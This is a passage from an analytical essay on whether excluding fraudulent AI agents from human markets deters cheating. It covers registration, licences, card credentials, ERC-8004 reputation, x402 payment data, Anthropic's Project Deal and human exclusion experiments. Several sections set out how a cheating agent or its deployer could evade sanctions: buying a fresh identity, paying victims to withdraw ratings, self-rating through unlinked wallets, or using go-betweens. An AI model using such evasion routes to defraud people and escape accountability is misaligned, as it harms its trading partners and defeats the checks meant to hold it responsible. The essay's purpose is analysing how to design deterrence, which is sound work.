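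However, an excluded agent could pay one in good standing to exchange its money. The go-between would want a fee to cover the risk to its own standing. If it would lose 90 by being excluded, a 1 percent risk of detection per period calls for a fee of 0.9. A risk of about 2.8 percent raises the fee to 2.56, which is enough to restore deterrence. That detection rate seems achievable, but a go-between with ten such clients could divide the fee among them, and the overseers would then need to catch it about 28 percent of the time to keep each client's share at 2.56.

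Tomašev and colleagues call permeability a "controllable design variable" but also say that no single actor controls it, so controlling it would require many actors to agree. Agreement is hard because a firm that trades with excluded agents keeps the profit, while everyone shares the harm from weaker deterrence. This difficulty is part of why they expect the agent economy to be permeable by default. At the extreme, they say, AI agents would simply take part in the human economy. The rules would then have to work through each agent's registration, licences, records and means of payment, because there would be no single border at which to enforce them.

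### Registration and licences

Registering each agent to an accountable person or firm makes it harder for the agent to shed its record. This does not itself change u, b or c, but it lets other people's refusals raise b and c. Registration can also link all the copies that one deployer runs. Hadfield and Koh point out that human identity had a similar history. The Qin state imposed surnames on its population as early as the fourth century BC, partly so that it could tax them.

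Registration won't deter fraud if a new identity is cheap. To get one, a deployer might set up a new company or pay a stranger to register the agent. If a new identity costs K and immediately restores the agent's old income, the cheat loses no more than K, however severe exclusion would otherwise be. Deterring a fraud worth 50 therefore requires K to be at least 50.

A registration fee of 50 would achieve this, but honest newcomers would have to pay it too. At δ = 0.9, nobody who expected to earn less than 5 per period would enter. A refundable deposit would discourage fewer honest newcomers.

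Licences affect u. Hadfield and Koh suggest that agents may need something like an occupational licence to work in law, finance or critical infrastructure, and that developers may have to build agents that use only approved platforms. If 32 percent of an agent's AI income came from licensed work, the threat of losing the licence would be enough to deter it, provided it couldn't fill the time with unlicensed work. Much of what agents sell to one another, such as data cleaning, would probably need no licence.

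Another weakness is that a licensing body would mostly test agents before deployment. It might establish that an agent can draft a contract, but not whether the deployer will later tell it to keep customers' deposits. Licensing also limits competition, which may raise v for licensed agents and so strengthen the threat of losing the licence, but their customers pay higher prices as a result.

### Records that an agent can edit

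Kandori's labels keep people honest because the community updates them. In *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records*, Pei (2024) asked what happens if people can edit their own records.

In Pei's model, players meet strangers at random, and each meeting produces a signal about how a player behaved. The player can erase the signal before it enters the record but cannot invent a better one. A new partner sees the signals that remain, but not how many meetings the player has had or when they happened. Pei's example is a restaurant that pays customers to withdraw bad reviews. He also cites research finding that only 0.07 percent of eBay reviews were negative, though a much larger share of buyers were dissatisfied.

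Pei proves that this leaves no reason for honesty if players live long enough, even though only honest dealing produces good signals. A player who cheats can erase the signal and keep the record they already had, so cheating never worsens their prospects. They will cooperate only when doing so improves their prospects enough to make up for what they give up by not cheating. But prospects can improve only so far, and a player whose prospects can improve no further cheats from then on.

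The proof gives a ceiling on how often players cooperate. Let σ be the probability that a player survives to the next period, and let δ be σ multiplied by the weight that a surviving player gives to next period's income. Let D be the gap between the best and worst payoffs, and m the least that a player gives up by cooperating. The average probability of cooperation is then at most

[(1 − σ)/(1 − δ)] × δD/m.

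In an invented example, two cooperators get 2 each, two cheats get 1 each, and a cheat who meets a cooperator gets 4 while the cooperator gets 0. Surviving players give the next period 0.9 times the weight of the current one. If players live for 100 periods on average, they cooperate at most 33 percent of the time. The maximum falls to 3.6 percent for an average life of 1,000 periods and to below 0.4 percent for 10,000.

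Players with very short lives don't cooperate either, because they have too little future to protect. At lifespans between the extremes, Pei finds that some cooperation can survive if a player gives up less by cooperating when their partner cheats than when their partner cooperates. But only newcomers cooperate, and they stop once they have one good signal. After that they cheat everybody and benefit from the cooperation of later newcomers.

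Software does not age, so an AI agent could be the sort of long-lived player for whom cooperation collapses. Pei notes that the model is equivalent to one in which players live on but their records disappear at random. A rule that occasionally wiped agents' records might therefore bring long-lived agents into the middle range, though it would also erase records of cheating.

Another remedy is to show how many jobs an agent has done. Pei's impossibility result assumes that an erased signal leaves no trace. If traders could see that an agent had completed 100 jobs but had only 60 reviews, they could ask about the other 40. A public ledger of payments might supply the job count, unless the agent took some payments through another wallet. Pei's proof would not apply if the count were visible, but he does not show that cooperation would then recover.

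### Card credentials and portable identities

Card networks have begun to offer agents credentials tied to a known customer. In June 2026, Mastercard (2026) announced a service for payments among agents. It gives every agent a credential, lets organisations set spending limits, and settles payments by card, bank account or stablecoin. Mastercard's product page, *Agent Pay for Machines*, gives the example of a coffee shop that approves its agent's plan and budget for a website. The agent then buys images, a domain name and hosting without asking again.

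Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* (2026), a draft specification, links an agent's purchases to a person through a chain of signed credentials. A credential provider vouches for the user for about a year. The user authorises the agent, within limits such as a maximum price or a list of merchants, for between 24 hours and 30 days, after which the agent loses its authority unless the user renews it. The agent signs each purchase with a credential that lasts about five minutes.

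Visa similarly vets agents before giving them a signing key, according to VentureBeat. Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* explains how a merchant checks an agent's signature against a public key to confirm that Visa has approved the agent.

If a network withdrew an agent's credential, the agent would lose trading partners who insisted on one, which would lower u. It would also have to pay its suppliers some other way, which might raise c. But Mastercard's specification gives merchants and banks evidence that an agent stayed within its user's instructions, so an agent whose deployer told it to cheat would still pass. And because the specification concerns purchases, it would not record whether an agent delivered what it sold.

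The deployer could withdraw its own agent's authority, but a deployer that profits from cheating has no reason to. A credential provider or network would have to withdraw it instead, and would need a rule for deciding who had cheated. Mastercard's specification excludes dispute resolution from its scope. A draft published by the IETF (2026), an internet standards body, ties each agent to a named human and allows immediate revocation, but its example is an agent compromised by an attacker.

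ERC-8004, the proposed Ethereum standard for agents' identities and reputations, takes nearly the opposite approach. It is meant to give every agent a "portable, censorship-resistant identifier" (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025). Anyone with a wallet can register an agent without giving a person's name. The identity is a token on the blockchain that its owner can transfer. *What is ERC-8004?* (Singh, 2026) reports that the identity and reputation registries have been live since January 2026 and now run on more than twenty networks, although the standard is still a draft.

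The registry has no official score and nobody who can expel an agent, so it can affect only b, and only if traders read the ratings and act on them. An earlier version, described in documentation from Ethereum, required an agent to authorise a client before the client could rate it, so a cheat could have blocked complaints in advance. Singh says any address can now rate any agent, except that owners and operators can't rate their own.

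A cheat could still pay its victim to revoke a bad rating, much as in Pei's model. According to the earlier documentation, results leave out revoked ratings by default, but a trader can ask to see them. The blockchain also keeps a permanent trace of each rating, so it would be safer for the cheat to pay the victim never to leave one.

Singh lists several other ways to evade the system. New wallets cost nothing, so a deployer can give its own agent good ratings through wallets that nobody has linked to it. Singh recommends relying on ratings that come from known clients or with proof of payment, though a deployer could presumably pay itself from a second wallet. Reputation also stays on one blockchain, so an agent with a bad record can register on another and look like a newcomer.

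The owner can also sell an established identity along with its reputation. If such an identity sells for 40, then K is 40, and an agent that can gain 50 by cheating will cheat and buy another. But these sales can also help deterrence. A deployer about to close down would ordinarily have nothing to lose by cheating its last customer. If it can sell its agent's identity, it has a reason to protect that identity's reputation until the sale. Hadfield and Koh leave open whether agents should be able to trade their records.

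Card networks can therefore shut an agent out, but they collect little evidence of how it treats its customers. ERC-8004, which can't shut anyone out, collects that evidence as ratings, and a network could check them before renewing an agent's credential. The two systems already share some backers. Coinbase and Google both helped write ERC-8004. Coinbase also supports Mastercard's payment service, and Google developed Verifiable Intent with Mastercard.

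### The costs of a stricter border

Stricter rules will sometimes exclude honest agents. Visa notes that merchants' bot-detection systems can mistakenly block legitimate agents' transactions. Hadfield and Koh ask whether an agent that broke a contract by accident should stay on a blacklist permanently. Such mistakes are unfair to honest deployers and weaken deterrence, because honesty no longer guarantees that an agent will keep its income.

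Suppose an honest agent has a chance e, in each period, of permanent exclusion by mistake. The future loss from cheating becomes

δ(1 − e)(v − w)/(1 − δ(1 − e)).

With w = 4 and no mistakes, the loss is 54, enough to deter a fraud worth 50. A mistake rate of 0.8 percent per period brings the loss below 50. If the agent could earn nothing elsewhere, exclusion would still deter the fraud at mistake rates of up to about 7.4 percent. Exclusion therefore stops deterring the fraud at a much lower mistake rate when the AI market pays well.

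Wrongful exclusions would also make the AI market more useful to cheats. Each honest agent that people wrongly drop is another potential partner there, which tends to raise u. AI traders would learn that many agents on the human blacklist were reliable, so they would have less reason to honour it, and b would fall. A right of appeal would limit the damage, but hearings cost money, and cheats would appeal too.

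Privacy is harder to protect under a system that tracks deployers from one agent to the next. Fourez (2026), in *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*, says that Verifiable Intent shares only the information each party needs. A merchant might confirm that an agent had a valid credential without learning much about its owner. But for exclusion to follow a deployer to its next agent, someone has to know which agents belong to that deployer, and whoever holds that information can leak it or hand it to a government.

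Whoever keeps the blacklist gains power over every agent that needs to stay off it. If an excluded agent could earn nothing, an honest one would pay up to 10 per period to remain in good standing. The keeper could charge for this openly or demand favours. Any charge reduces what good standing is worth, and once it exceeded 4.44 per period, an agent that could gain 50 by cheating would be better off doing so. Competition between networks would hold charges down, but an agent expelled by one could apply to another unless the networks shared their blacklists.

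A country that stayed open to excluded agents could collect fees and taxes from them, while people elsewhere suffered most of the fraud. Other countries would then lose business by enforcing the blacklist, and some might stop. Countries that kept enforcing it would still have some leverage, because a deployer that wants to spend its money in a large economy has to bring it there. A large economy could refuse payments from places that ignored its blacklist, though this would also block payments from honest agents based in those places.

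### Making good standing worth more

People could deter cheating by raising v instead of lowering w. In the running example, an excluded agent earns 7, and exclusion would deter cheating if agents in good standing earned 12.56 instead of 10.

Giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm might have this effect. The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue for these rights in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024). They are concerned with violent conflict between humans and AI systems whose goals differ from ours, not with commercial fraud. They argue that without these rights, each side might do best by attacking first. Enforceable contracts would let both gain from trade over many years, so each would lose more by starting a fight.

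Giving a single agent such rights could raise v without anyone having to pay the agent more for the same work. People would agree to deals they now avoid because nobody can enforce them, and both sides could gain. This is an advantage over restrictions at the border, which deter cheating by destroying or blocking trade.

But the same rights would also be useful in the AI-to-AI market. If an agent could enforce its contracts with other agents, u would probably rise along with v. If both rose by 2.56, v − w would still be 3, and the agent would still cheat. Rights strengthen deterrence only if they are worth more in dealings with people than with other agents, or if an agent loses them when people exclude it.

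An agent that had lost the right to sue would be in a poor position to trade, since AI traders could cheat it without fear of being sued. The Maghribi traders Greif studied supposedly left a cheat equally unprotected. But Salib and Goldstein's case for peace requires AI systems to expect their rights to last, and an agent would have less reason to expect this if it could lose its rights through a disputed blacklist entry. A wrongly excluded agent would also have no way to clear its name unless it could still challenge the exclusion in court.

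## What AI agents earn from one another now

The first two views disagree about how much an excluded agent would have left after trading with other agents and paying its costs. In the running example, AI customers would pay it 8 per period, compared with the 10 it had earned from people, but the 8 is invented. Data on the payments agents make today give some idea of how close the real market is to that figure.

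Most published figures come from x402, because it settles payments on blockchains that anyone can inspect. When an agent asks a website for something, such as a search result, the site replies with a price. The agent's wallet then signs a payment, usually in USDC, and a company called a facilitator submits it to the blockchain and covers the transaction fee. Nobody has to open an account or approve the purchase.

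According to Tech Times, about 69,000 active agents had made more than 165 million x402 payments, worth roughly $50 million, by late April 2026. Tech Times described the agents as buyers, so the average of about $725 per agent is closer to what an agent had spent than to what it had earned.

### Why the counts differ

Tech Times gives no source for its totals. FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026) gave the same two totals in mid-October, more than five months later, although x402 had kept running. At least one article's figures are probably out of date or come from a narrower count.

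The most thorough count of x402 payments, by Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, covers 280 days up to 23 June 2026. They looked for every payment on Base, the blockchain that the exchange Coinbase operates, and made a rougher count on Solana. x402 payments are hard to count because, as *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) notes, they look the same on a blockchain as other USDC transfers that a payer has authorised by signature. All transfers of this kind on Base came to $772 million, of which Ling and colleagues counted only the $44.1 million sent by known facilitators.

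Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* gives a much lower value. It summarises a study that Visa paid for and carried out with the data firm Artemis. The study left out trades identified as tests or fakes. Chainalysis, another data firm, has a later count for Base, but *Yapay zekanın kripto ödemeleri 138 milyonu aştı* notes that it covers payments, not users or dollars.

| Count | Up to | Payments | Value |
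|---|---|---|---|
| Tech Times | late April 2026 | over 165 million | about $50 million |
| Visa and Artemis, without identified tests and fakes | 21 April 2026 | 109.6 million | $15.0 million |
| Ling and colleagues, Base | 23 June 2026 | 136.7 million | $44.1 million |
| Ling and colleagues, Solana | 23 June 2026 | 49.5 million | $9.0 million |
| Chainalysis, Base | September 2026 | over 138 million | not given |

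The $50 million is therefore plausible as a total that includes everything, but the number of agents is much less certain. Ling and colleagues found 491,587 paying wallets on Base, which would put average spending at about $90 instead of $725. Neither average describes a typical agent, because one operator can run hundreds of wallets and a few wallets account for most of the spending. The Defiant's *Visa's Sheffield Pegs Adjusted x402 Volume at $19M* reports that a later Visa and Artemis analysis put the adjusted total at $19 million, with about 4,000 wallets accounting for roughly 90 percent of it.

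Monthly figures differ even more. The protocol's website, x402.org, listed $24 million in payments over 30 days. CryptoRank reports that the data firm Allium counted just over $3 million for the same length of time and Artemis less than $2 million. In May, Bitcoinist's *Coinbase's Base Unveils New Infrastructure For AI-Controlled Crypto Wallets* cited a fourth tracker's figure of $1.1 million. The website's figure is the least trustworthy. Particle News' *Coinbase's x402 tops 100 million transactions on Base* quoted it as $24.24 million in June, and Solana Compass' *Solana flips Base in daily x402 transactions for the first time* quoted the same amount in August, so the site had probably stopped updating it.

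### Fake and internal payments

Sending fake payments costs almost nothing, because the facilitator covers the fee. Ling and colleagues estimate that fees for all 137 million payments on Base came to about $356,000. Fake payments can also raise a service's place in public rankings, which order services by how many payments they complete. In November 2025, three wallets paid themselves about 27 million times, then stopped within the same two seconds. The number of payments fell sharply when the largest facilitator began charging for each one on 1 January 2026, though some of the biggest operators were also winding down around then.

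Ling and colleagues traced where the money in each payment came from and where it went afterwards.

| What the records on Base show | Share of payments | Value |
|---|---|---|
| A wallet paid itself, or the money never left a closed group of wallets | 21.2% | $23.9 million |
| Payer and seller belonged to the same linked group | 63.8% | $7.4 million |
| The seller was outside any group linked to the payer | 15.0% | $12.8 million |

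Only the payments in the first row are certainly fake. The second row could include a company that holds wallets for many real customers and moves money among them. But some groups in that row look odd. One operator's 337 wallets sent 31.6 million payments to a single address, which returned 98 percent of the money to the wallet that had funded those 337 wallets.

Another large group on Base belongs to the payments company t54, and only 0.9 percent of its payments went to anyone outside the group. CoinTurk's *XRPL üzerinde AI ajan ödemeleri 10 milyon işlemi aştı* reports t54 founder Chandler Fang's claim that agents have made more than 10 million payments through the company's service on another blockchain, mostly for AI computing. The number of payments is poor evidence that those customers are real, though they may be.

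Independent trade on Base was worth at most $20.3 million, the sum of the last two rows. The Visa and Artemis totals of $15 million and $19 million are similar, though they cover several blockchains and use a different method. The lower limit is $187,861, which is all that Ling and colleagues could trace from outside payers to services in the main public catalogue. The true figure is probably higher, because the catalogue omits private services.

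In test trades at an event in Abu Dhabi in October 2026, agents bought coffee and paid one another for services. They spent just over $1,000 in total from wallets preloaded with credits, according to Khaleej Times' *AI agents start spending real money, signalling new commerce shift* (2026). The payments worked, but they don't show what an agent could earn if nobody were handing out credits.

### What sellers take in

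An excluded agent would need to sell, so what sellers receive matters more than what buyers spend. The catalogue listed 25,163 services on Base, but Ling and colleagues traced them to only 811 different recipients. Of these, 624 had received at least one payment. The median recipient among those 624 had received $3.96 in total, and only 97 had received $100 or more.

An agent that spent 50 cents a day on models and hosting would need $140 to break even over the 280 days. At least 527 of those 624 recipients received less than that, although some may have joined late or also sold through other channels. Most had probably never tried to cover their costs with this income, so a capable agent that tried might do better.

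Ling and colleagues found very few wallets that earned money from some agents and spent it on others, though many would do so if agents were already supporting one another. Two wallets almost never paid each other, and few wallets passed money along a chain. The largest sellers shared almost no customers. Some of this activity could be hidden if agents use separate wallets for earning and spending. But the same pattern would appear if agents were simply customers of ordinary businesses.

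What agents buy also suggests this. FintecDaily, drawing on Chainalysis, reports that the largest category of purchases is output from AI models, followed by data and search. Human firms sell all of these. An answer from a model might cost two cents, and a piece of code eight cents.

An autonomous agent could sell them too, and its sales would look the same as a firm's on the blockchain. Dune's *Agentic payments*, the documentation for a widely available dataset, classifies every agent payment as a trade between businesses, so researchers can't use that label to tell agent sellers from firms. The amount of fake trade has a known lower limit, but how the rest divides between payments to firms and payments to other agents is unknown. Firms probably receive most of it.

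### Who supplies the money

Agents today mostly seem to spend budgets that somebody gives them, rather than refilling their wallets from their own sales. wallstreet-online's *KI-Agenten wickeln 138 Millionen Krypto-Transaktionen ab* describes developers giving agents a budget for computing, web data and programming tools. By the third quarter of 2026, the median wallet made its first payment 18 minutes after receiving money, compared with 73 days in late 2025. BTC-ECHO's *USDC im Aufwind?* reports that Chainalysis takes this as a sign that people now set up wallets for particular tasks.

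Wallets also need regular refills. Of the wallets first funded in the second quarter of 2026 that had made payments on at least two days, 89.3 percent received more money within 30 days. This is good evidence of repeated use, but it doesn't show whether the refills came from a person or from the agent's earnings. Together with the 18-minute figure, it looks more like people are giving agents a budget than like agents are supporting themselves.

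The timing of payments is another clue. Wallets that paid for advertised services were usually much busier at some hours than at others, as they would be if people's working hours drove the demand. The suspect groups paid at nearly the same rate around the clock. An agent with no human user would have no obvious reason to be busier during working hours.

Even where agents hire one another, the money can come from a person. In the earlier example, an agent sells market reports to people and hires another agent to clean the data. If a report costs 10 and the cleaning costs 3, a tracker records 13 in payments, 3 of it between agents, but all the money came from the human customer. If people stopped buying reports, both agents would lose their income. In such cases, trade between agents is part of human trade rather than an alternative to it. The test market in *Diagon* has the same structure,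 because every agent there gets its tasks from a principal.

This weakens the first view only a little, because an excluded agent could still support itself through such work unless the people paying for it found out and objected.

The fastest growth is in agents that shop for people. Inc. Russia (2026) reports that daily spending through an agent wallet from the payments company Stripe rose almost 80-fold between early September and mid-November 2026. Travel accounted for over 40 percent of the spending, but Stripe did not disclose the amounts. Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* (2026) cites an eMarketer forecast that agents will complete $1.44 billion in US online retail sales this year. That is about 70 times the most that independent trade on Base could have been worth over 280 days. A cheat that humans had excluded could sell to these shopping agents only if their users, or those users' rules,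 allowed it.

### Project Deal

In December 2025, Anthropic ran a market in which AI agents handled both sides of every deal. *Project Deal* (2026) reports that the company recruited 69 employees in San Francisco and gave each a $100 budget. Anthropic's Claude model interviewed them about which belongings they would sell, what they might buy and how they wanted their agents to bargain. The agents then spent a week posting offers and haggling on Slack, the company's messaging system, without consulting the employees.

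Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once, but the employees honoured only the deals from one. In that version, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items. The employees then met and swapped the goods. They generally rated the deals as fair, and 46 percent said they would pay for a similar service.

In two of the markets, Anthropic compared two of its models by giving each person an even chance of getting the stronger Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. People with Opus completed about two more deals on average. Opus also sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku did, and the average price was about $20. People with Haiku did not seem to notice they were worse off. These differences give a rough idea of what an excluded agent might lose if it had to switch to a weaker model, though the loss would depend on the work.

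Project Deal shows that agents can negotiate and close ordinary sales by themselves, but not that they could earn a living from one another. The goods belonged to people, who also received the proceeds, and Anthropic supplied the budgets. Every dollar a seller received came from a buyer in the same group, so the agents brought in no money from outside. The participants were also coworkers who had volunteered, and no agent had a record of cheating.

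One agent bought something for itself, though the money came from a person's budget. An employee named Mikaela had told her agent it could buy itself something for under $5, and it chose 19 ping-pong balls for $3. Anthropic keeps them in the office on Claude's behalf.

### The new services and what holds them back

Several companies launched services in 2026 that could make trade between agents easier. On 7 May, Amazon introduced AgentCore Payments, built with Coinbase and Stripe. According to Tech Times, an agent running on Amazon's Bedrock platform can find a paid service while it works, pay through x402 and carry on without human approval. Warner Bros. Discovery was testing AgentCore Payments for premium content.

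PYMNTS's *Mastercard Enables AI Agents to Pay Each Other* (2026) reports that Mastercard's service for payments among agents followed on 10 June, with more than 30 initial partners. In October, *AI agents are shopping like never before* (Roberts, 2026) described a Mastercard demonstration in which the owner of a granola-bar business gives her agent $400 for a social media campaign. The agent spends the money on advertising, images, music and a script. Some of the sellers could be agents, but the money originally comes from the owner.

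On 30 June, the cryptocurrency exchange OKX opened a marketplace where AI agents can hire and pay one another, using technology that also gives them lasting identities. This comes closest to the AI-to-AI market of the first view. PYMNTS's *OKX Launches Marketplace for AI Agents to Do Business* (2026) reports that OKX is aiming it at cryptocurrency developers and people who run businesses alone. An OKX executive thinks agent commerce could be worth a trillion dollars within five years, but he has a service to sell, and his forecast is for total trade rather than any agent's profit.

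Visa describes several obstacles to this kind of trade. A fixed card fee can cost more than a small purchase, so stablecoins have an advantage for payments of a few cents. Liability is harder to solve, because the user, the platform, the model's developer and the merchant might blame one another if an agent buys the wrong thing or someone tricks it into paying. The process for disputing card payments also relies on a clear order placed at human speed. There is no settled way to reverse a mistake after money has passed through a chain of agents that trade thousands of times an hour.

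These problems reduce what an excluded agent could earn, because buyers will hesitate to pay a seller much if they can't get their money back. The same problems also make small frauds easier. Tech Times notes that stablecoin payments lack the chargeback protection that card networks offer, so a seller that delivers nothing may keep the money. But Chainalysis found that more than 87 percent of x402 payments on Base were for 10 cents or less. A seller would have to cheat a huge number of these buyers to gain as much as it could from one human customer who spends a lot.

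Many agents still can't complete a purchase alone. CryptoSlate's *Tiny x402 payments expose the approval gap holding AI agents back* reports that some wallets require a person to approve payments. Cointelegraph's *OpenAI launches AI payments in ChatGPT with Visa, Mastercard and Amex* reports that the ChatGPT wallet OpenAI launched in November does too, but that OpenAI plans to allow purchases within preset limits. As these controls loosen, an excluded agent might find more customers, so the small receipts of 2026 are weak evidence about how large w could become.

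### The missing measurement

To settle the disagreement, we would need to know an agent's income after it has lost its human customers and paid its running costs. Gross payments can greatly overstate this income. Suppose an excluded agent takes in 8 per period from AI customers but pays 5 for models, hosting and fees, leaving it with 3. If the 10 per period it earned from people was also net of costs, exclusion still takes away 7 per period, and the future loss of 63 is enough to deter a fraud worth 50. Looking only at the gross 8 would make it seem that the agent had little to lose.

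Marketplace operators are in the best position to measure this. They could link the wallets that belong to each deployer, ignore payments between those wallets, and subtract each agent's bills from its sales. To estimate w, they would need to compare agents' net income before and after they lost their human customers, for instance because a large shop or card network dropped them. Agents that left the human market by choice would be a poor substitute, since they probably left because they had good prospects elsewhere.

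The operators should count income from AI customers that resell to people, because an excluded agent can support itself on that income. But they should record it separately, because it would disappear if people made their suppliers enforce the blacklist. The rest would come from AI customers spending money they had not received from people, either directly or through other agents. Nobody seems to have published either figure for any agent.

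## What happened when excluded people could trade elsewhere

People have punished cheats by exclusion for centuries, so there is far more evidence about people than about AI agents. Three laboratory experiments and three cases from outside the laboratory help to show whether exclusion still deters people who could do well elsewhere, and whether members keep refusing to deal with a cheat when they would profit from a deal. The outside option, w, did not vary on its own in any of the six, so none of them shows how good an alternative has to be before exclusion fails.

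### When members keep trading with a cheat

In Hajikhameneh and Rubin's experiment, principals who saw that an agent had a bad reputation could still entrust money to the agent, and they did so 28 percent of the time. They usually lost money, because agents with bad reputations split the return between 19 and 40 percent of the time, depending on the type of session. After allowing for bad luck, a principal who trusted one could expect to get back between 3.6 and 7.6 francs, the experiment's currency, compared with 10 for keeping the money.

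Cheats earned a good income from this misplaced trust. The table combines what an agent could earn (10 francs without trade, 20 for splitting the return and 40 for taking it all) with how often principals trusted each kind of agent in the sessions where reporting was free.

| Chance of bad luck | Principals who trusted an agent with a bad reputation | Income per period of an agent with a bad reputation who always cheats | Income per period of an agent with a clean record who always splits |
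|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 17.5 | 19.5 |
| 5% | 42% | 22.6 | 18.8 |
| 10% | 29% | 18.7 | 18.5 |
| 30% | 26% | 17.8 | 18.3 |

When the chance of bad luck was 5 or 10 percent, the persistent cheat would have earned more than the honest agent, and this was also true when reporting cost 5 francs. In the honesty condition, w was close to or above v, even though these agents had no second market. Their outside option came from group members who ignored the warning.

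With no bad luck, a bad reputation cost an agent only 2 francs per period, while the first fraud gained it 20. The game lasted 12 periods, so on these averages an agent who first cheated after the second period would have gained more than it lost. Yet agents with clean records split the return 94 percent of the time. The players weren't told when the game would end, so some may have expected it to last longer. Others may have wanted to be fair, or overestimated the cost of a bad reputation.

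The honesty of these agents is the part of the result least likely to apply to AI agents. An AI agent with access to market data could work out how much money a bad reputation would lose it, and we can't assume that it would want to be fair. The losses from partial compliance are more likely to apply, since they depend on payments rather than conscience. If a quarter of traders ignore a blacklist and a cheat can rob each of them, the cheat may lose very little by being blacklisted.

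Among principals who received nothing from an agent with a clean record, 78 to 100 percent reported the agent when reporting was free, but only 28 to 50 percent did when it cost 5 francs. AI agents could file a report for almost nothing, so their reporting rate would probably be closer to the rate when reporting was free, unless they had to prove their case.

Real traders also give people the benefit of the doubt. Hajikhameneh and Rubin cite research by McMillan and Woodruff on merchants in Vietnam, who often kept dealing with people known to have broken an agreement. The merchants knew that some of those people had probably been honest but unlucky.

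### Expulsion from a group

*Cooperation under the threat of expulsion in a public goods experiment* (Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman, 2005) reports an experiment in which group members could not ignore an exclusion. The experiment put 128 students at Brown University into groups of 16. In each of 15 periods, every student received 10 experimental dollars and decided how much to pay into a shared account. Each dollar in the account paid 20 cents to every member, so contributing a dollar produced $3.20 for the group but only 20 cents for the contributor. Each student earned 32 experimental dollars per period if everyone contributed everything and 10 if nobody contributed.

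In some runs, members could vote after each period to expel one another. If at least half the group voted against someone, that person had to leave for the rest of the run. The expelled members then played the same game among themselves, but with 5 dollars per period instead of 10 and no power to expel anyone.

Without expulsion, students' average contributions fell from 67 percent of their money in the first period to 8 percent in the last. When the same students then played with expulsion, contributions among the remaining members started at 83 percent and approached 98 percent by the twelfth period. Other groups played with expulsion twice, and in periods 10 to 13 of the second run every remaining member contributed everything. Groups expelled 32 people in 12 runs, fewer than three per run on average.

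Exclusion worked here because the alternative paid very little. In their 2004 working paper, Cinyabuguma and colleagues reported that members earned about five times as much as the people they had expelled, a gap of roughly 20 dollars per period. Each dollar contributed returned only 20 cents to each person, so the expelled could gain by cooperating only if at least six of them did so, and no run had six expelled people. Even if six had contributed everything, each would have earned only 6 dollars instead of 5.

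A member who contributed nothing in one period, instead of everything, gained 8 dollars. If expulsion was certain, losing 20 dollars in a single later period would more than cancel that gain. For a member who did this in the first period, with 14 still to come, losing about 57 cents in each later period would have been enough to cancel it. The experiment therefore shows that people respond to a very severe threat, but gives little evidence about a moderate one. According to the working paper, the result depends on the particular numbers chosen.

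The end of the game is a closer test of a weaker threat. Members did not vote after the last period, and contributions in that period dropped sharply. A member who expected this drop could expect to earn about 10 dollars in the last period by staying in the group and about 5 dollars after expulsion. Being expelled just before the last period would then cost only 5 dollars, less than the 8 dollars gained by contributing nothing. In some runs, contributions had already begun to fall in the fourteenth period, and the groups expelled several members who cheated late in the game.

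This fits the honesty condition, with v falling instead of w rising. It also shows that one person's income from good standing depends on other people's honesty. If good prospects in an AI-to-AI market led some agents to cheat people, trade with humans might become less profitable for the other agents, who would then have less to lose by cheating.

Members were willing to pay a little to punish. Each vote for a successful expulsion cost the voter 25 cents, and the group lost whatever the expelled person would have gone on contributing. Cinyabuguma and colleagues estimate this loss at about $2.83 for each remaining member. Players who cared only about money, and knew the same of everyone else, would never have voted to expel. Every person expelled was the lowest or next-lowest contributor. Some voters may have been annoyed at free riders, while others may have hoped to frighten the rest into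 contributing more.

Even when fewer than half voted to exclude someone, that person tended to contribute more in the next period. A blacklist could similarly warn an agent before excluding it, but the warning would come too late if the agent's first offence were one large fraud.

Voters in this experiment bore the cost of expelling someone only once. After the vote, members could not make private deals with the expelled person, so they did not face the daily temptation to do so that they would face in a market.

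### Choosing a group without punishment

The people expelled in that experiment could not choose where to go. In an experiment published in 2006 by Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach, people could move freely between a group with punishment and one without. Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues repeated it in seven European cities in *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited* (2023).

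Twelve people played for 30 rounds. Each round, everyone chose one of the two groups and then decided how many of 20 tokens to contribute to a shared project. The experimenters multiplied each group's contributions by 1.6 and divided the result equally among its members. Everyone then received 20 more tokens. In the group with sanctions, a member could spend one of these to take three tokens from another member or give another member one token.

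In the original experiment, 63 percent of participants first chose the group without sanctions, but by the last round 93 percent chose the one with sanctions. Six of the 84 participants were still choosing the group without sanctions at the end, so the original abstract's description of it as "fully depopulated" (quoted in Giberson 2006) is a slight exaggeration.

| Last round of the original experiment | With sanctions | Without sanctions |
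|---|---|---|
| Average contribution, out of 20 tokens | 19.3 | 3.2 |
| Average earnings in tokens | 51.4 | 41.9 |

If nobody in a group had contributed, each member would have earned 40 tokens. Cooperation therefore added 11.4 tokens in the group with sanctions and 1.9 in the group without. Before the fifth round, though, members of the group with sanctions earned less than the others, 36.7 tokens compared with 42.6.

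Lo Iacono and colleagues recruited 1,008 participants at seven laboratories. The results from five laboratories met every test set in advance for a successful replication. In Oxford, only 64 percent of participants chose sanctions in the last round. In Oxford and Warsaw, people in the group with sanctions did not earn significantly more than people in the group without them.

Nobody was excluded in this experiment, so it can't show whether exclusion deters cheating. It does suggest that people may do poorly in a place where cheating goes unpunished, because they cheat one another. An excluded AI agent might do poorly for the same reason in an AI-to-AI market with no way of enforcing deals. But the agents in that market could develop their own sanctions, and might apply them only to agents that cheated other AI traders.

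A market that lets anyone join may also become less valuable as cheats arrive. Cinyabuguma and colleagues describe an experiment by Ehrhart and Keser in which people could join any group they liked. Cooperative people had no protection from free riders, and the groups sustained little cooperation. In an experiment by Page and colleagues, participants ranked one another as possible partners, and high contributors then formed their own groups and kept cooperating. AI traders that chose their partners might protect their market in the same way.

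### Merchants who broke an embargo

Outside the laboratory, a group usually has to rely on each member to keep refusing to trade. Medieval merchants faced this problem when they tried to punish a foreign ruler for seizing their goods or failing to protect them from robbery. They could stay away from the ruler's trading centre, but an embargo makes goods scarce, so anyone who ignores it can sell at a high price. The ruler may also offer special terms to the first merchants who return.

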